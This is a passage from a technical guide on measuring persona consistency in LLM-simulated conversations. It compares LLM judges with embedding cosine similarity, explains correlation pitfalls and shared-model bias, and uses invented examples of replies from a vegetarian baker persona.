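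Judges also find some mismatches harder to detect than others. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* paired replies with the wrong personality. GPT-5.4 separated right from wrong pairs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, when the wrong personality was the direct opposite, such as low instead of high agreeableness. The AUC fell to 0.78 when the wrong personality was a different trait, such as high extraversion instead of high agreeableness. A judge may therefore catch a direct contradiction, such as a vegetarian who loves steak, but miss a reply that expresses a similar but incorrect trait.

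*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares what a simulated person claims with what it does. The simulated person fills in a personality questionnaire, then chooses what to do in 30 situations and answers 18 open questions. A judge scores only the open answers. The questionnaire and each kind of behaviour are scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, and consistency is the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the behaviour scores.

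A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting each list's average from its values. For example, the three-trait profiles (4, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 1) are exact opposites on a five-point scale. Their correlation is −1, but their cosine is 0.68 because all the scores are positive.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the simulated people's behaviour fitted their own questionnaire answers better than those of other simulated people, so the agreement did not come only from answers that any simulated person would give. For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, the questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with ratings from an online community. The method can't show that a simulated person is realistic, because the same language model produces both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour.

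### What agreement between cosine and a judge adds

If cosine similarity and a judge both give lower scores to random responses drawn from other dialogues, the cosine similarity is only weak independent support for the judge. The change of topic alone lowers the cosine similarity, and it would also lower the scores of a judge that only detects shared topics.

A correlation computed over both arms can be misleadingly high for the same reason. In the earlier invented example, the judge gave selected replies an average of 4.05 and cross-dialogue random replies 1.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.83 in each arm. Suppose the average cosine is 0.71 for selected replies and 0.62 for random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each arm, and that the two measures are unrelated within each arm, so cosine doesn't help predict which selected replies the judge prefers. With equal numbers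 of replies in the two arms, the overall correlation is still about 0.55, entirely because of the difference between the arms. Researchers should therefore report the correlation within each arm.

Agreement is more informative when all the replies are on the same topic, as they are when random candidates come from the same context. But if the system chooses its reply by cosine similarity, the chosen replies will have higher cosines by construction.

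The judge and the embedding model may also share weaknesses. In *Robusto-2*, the judge, one of the two embedding models and two of the ten systems under test came from the Qwen family or were built on it. The judge's average agreement score between people and models was 0.218 with those two systems and −0.004 without them. Agreement between a judge and an embedding model would be more convincing if they came from different companies.

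Cases where the two measures disagree can be more informative. Suppose a persona text reads "I never eat meat. I run a small bakery," and a friend asks where to eat on Friday. The table shows the expected results for a typical embedding model and a competent judge.

| Reply | Cosine with the persona | Judge's persona score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The grill on Mill Street. I love steak." | High | Low | The topic matches but the claim is opposite |
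| "Anywhere, if we're done by eight. I'm up at three for the ovens." | Low | High | The reply implies the job without naming it |
| "I never eat meat. I run a small bakery." | 1 | High | The reply copies the persona and ignores the question |

The reply that copies the persona scores high on both measures, although it is a bad reply. A judge that scores relevance separately should catch it. The human comparison in *EVAL4SIM* should also catch it if the character does this often.

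Disagreement between the cosines and the judge's scores can also reveal a fault in the judge. If a template error leaves the persona out of the prompt, the judge may give every reply a 3, while the cosines still differ between matched and shuffled personas. If a judge rewards polished writing, it may give a high persona score to a long, elegant reply that would suit any persona, and that reply's cosine may be no higher than the random baseline.

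A reply with a low cosine similarity and a high judge score may be a good indirect reply that the judge scored correctly, or a poor one that it scored too high. To find out which, a researcher can rank the replies by each measure, pick the 50 with the largest differences in rank, and have people rate them without seeing either score. Those ratings will be more useful for evaluating the judge than ratings of another 50 random replies that both measures score low.
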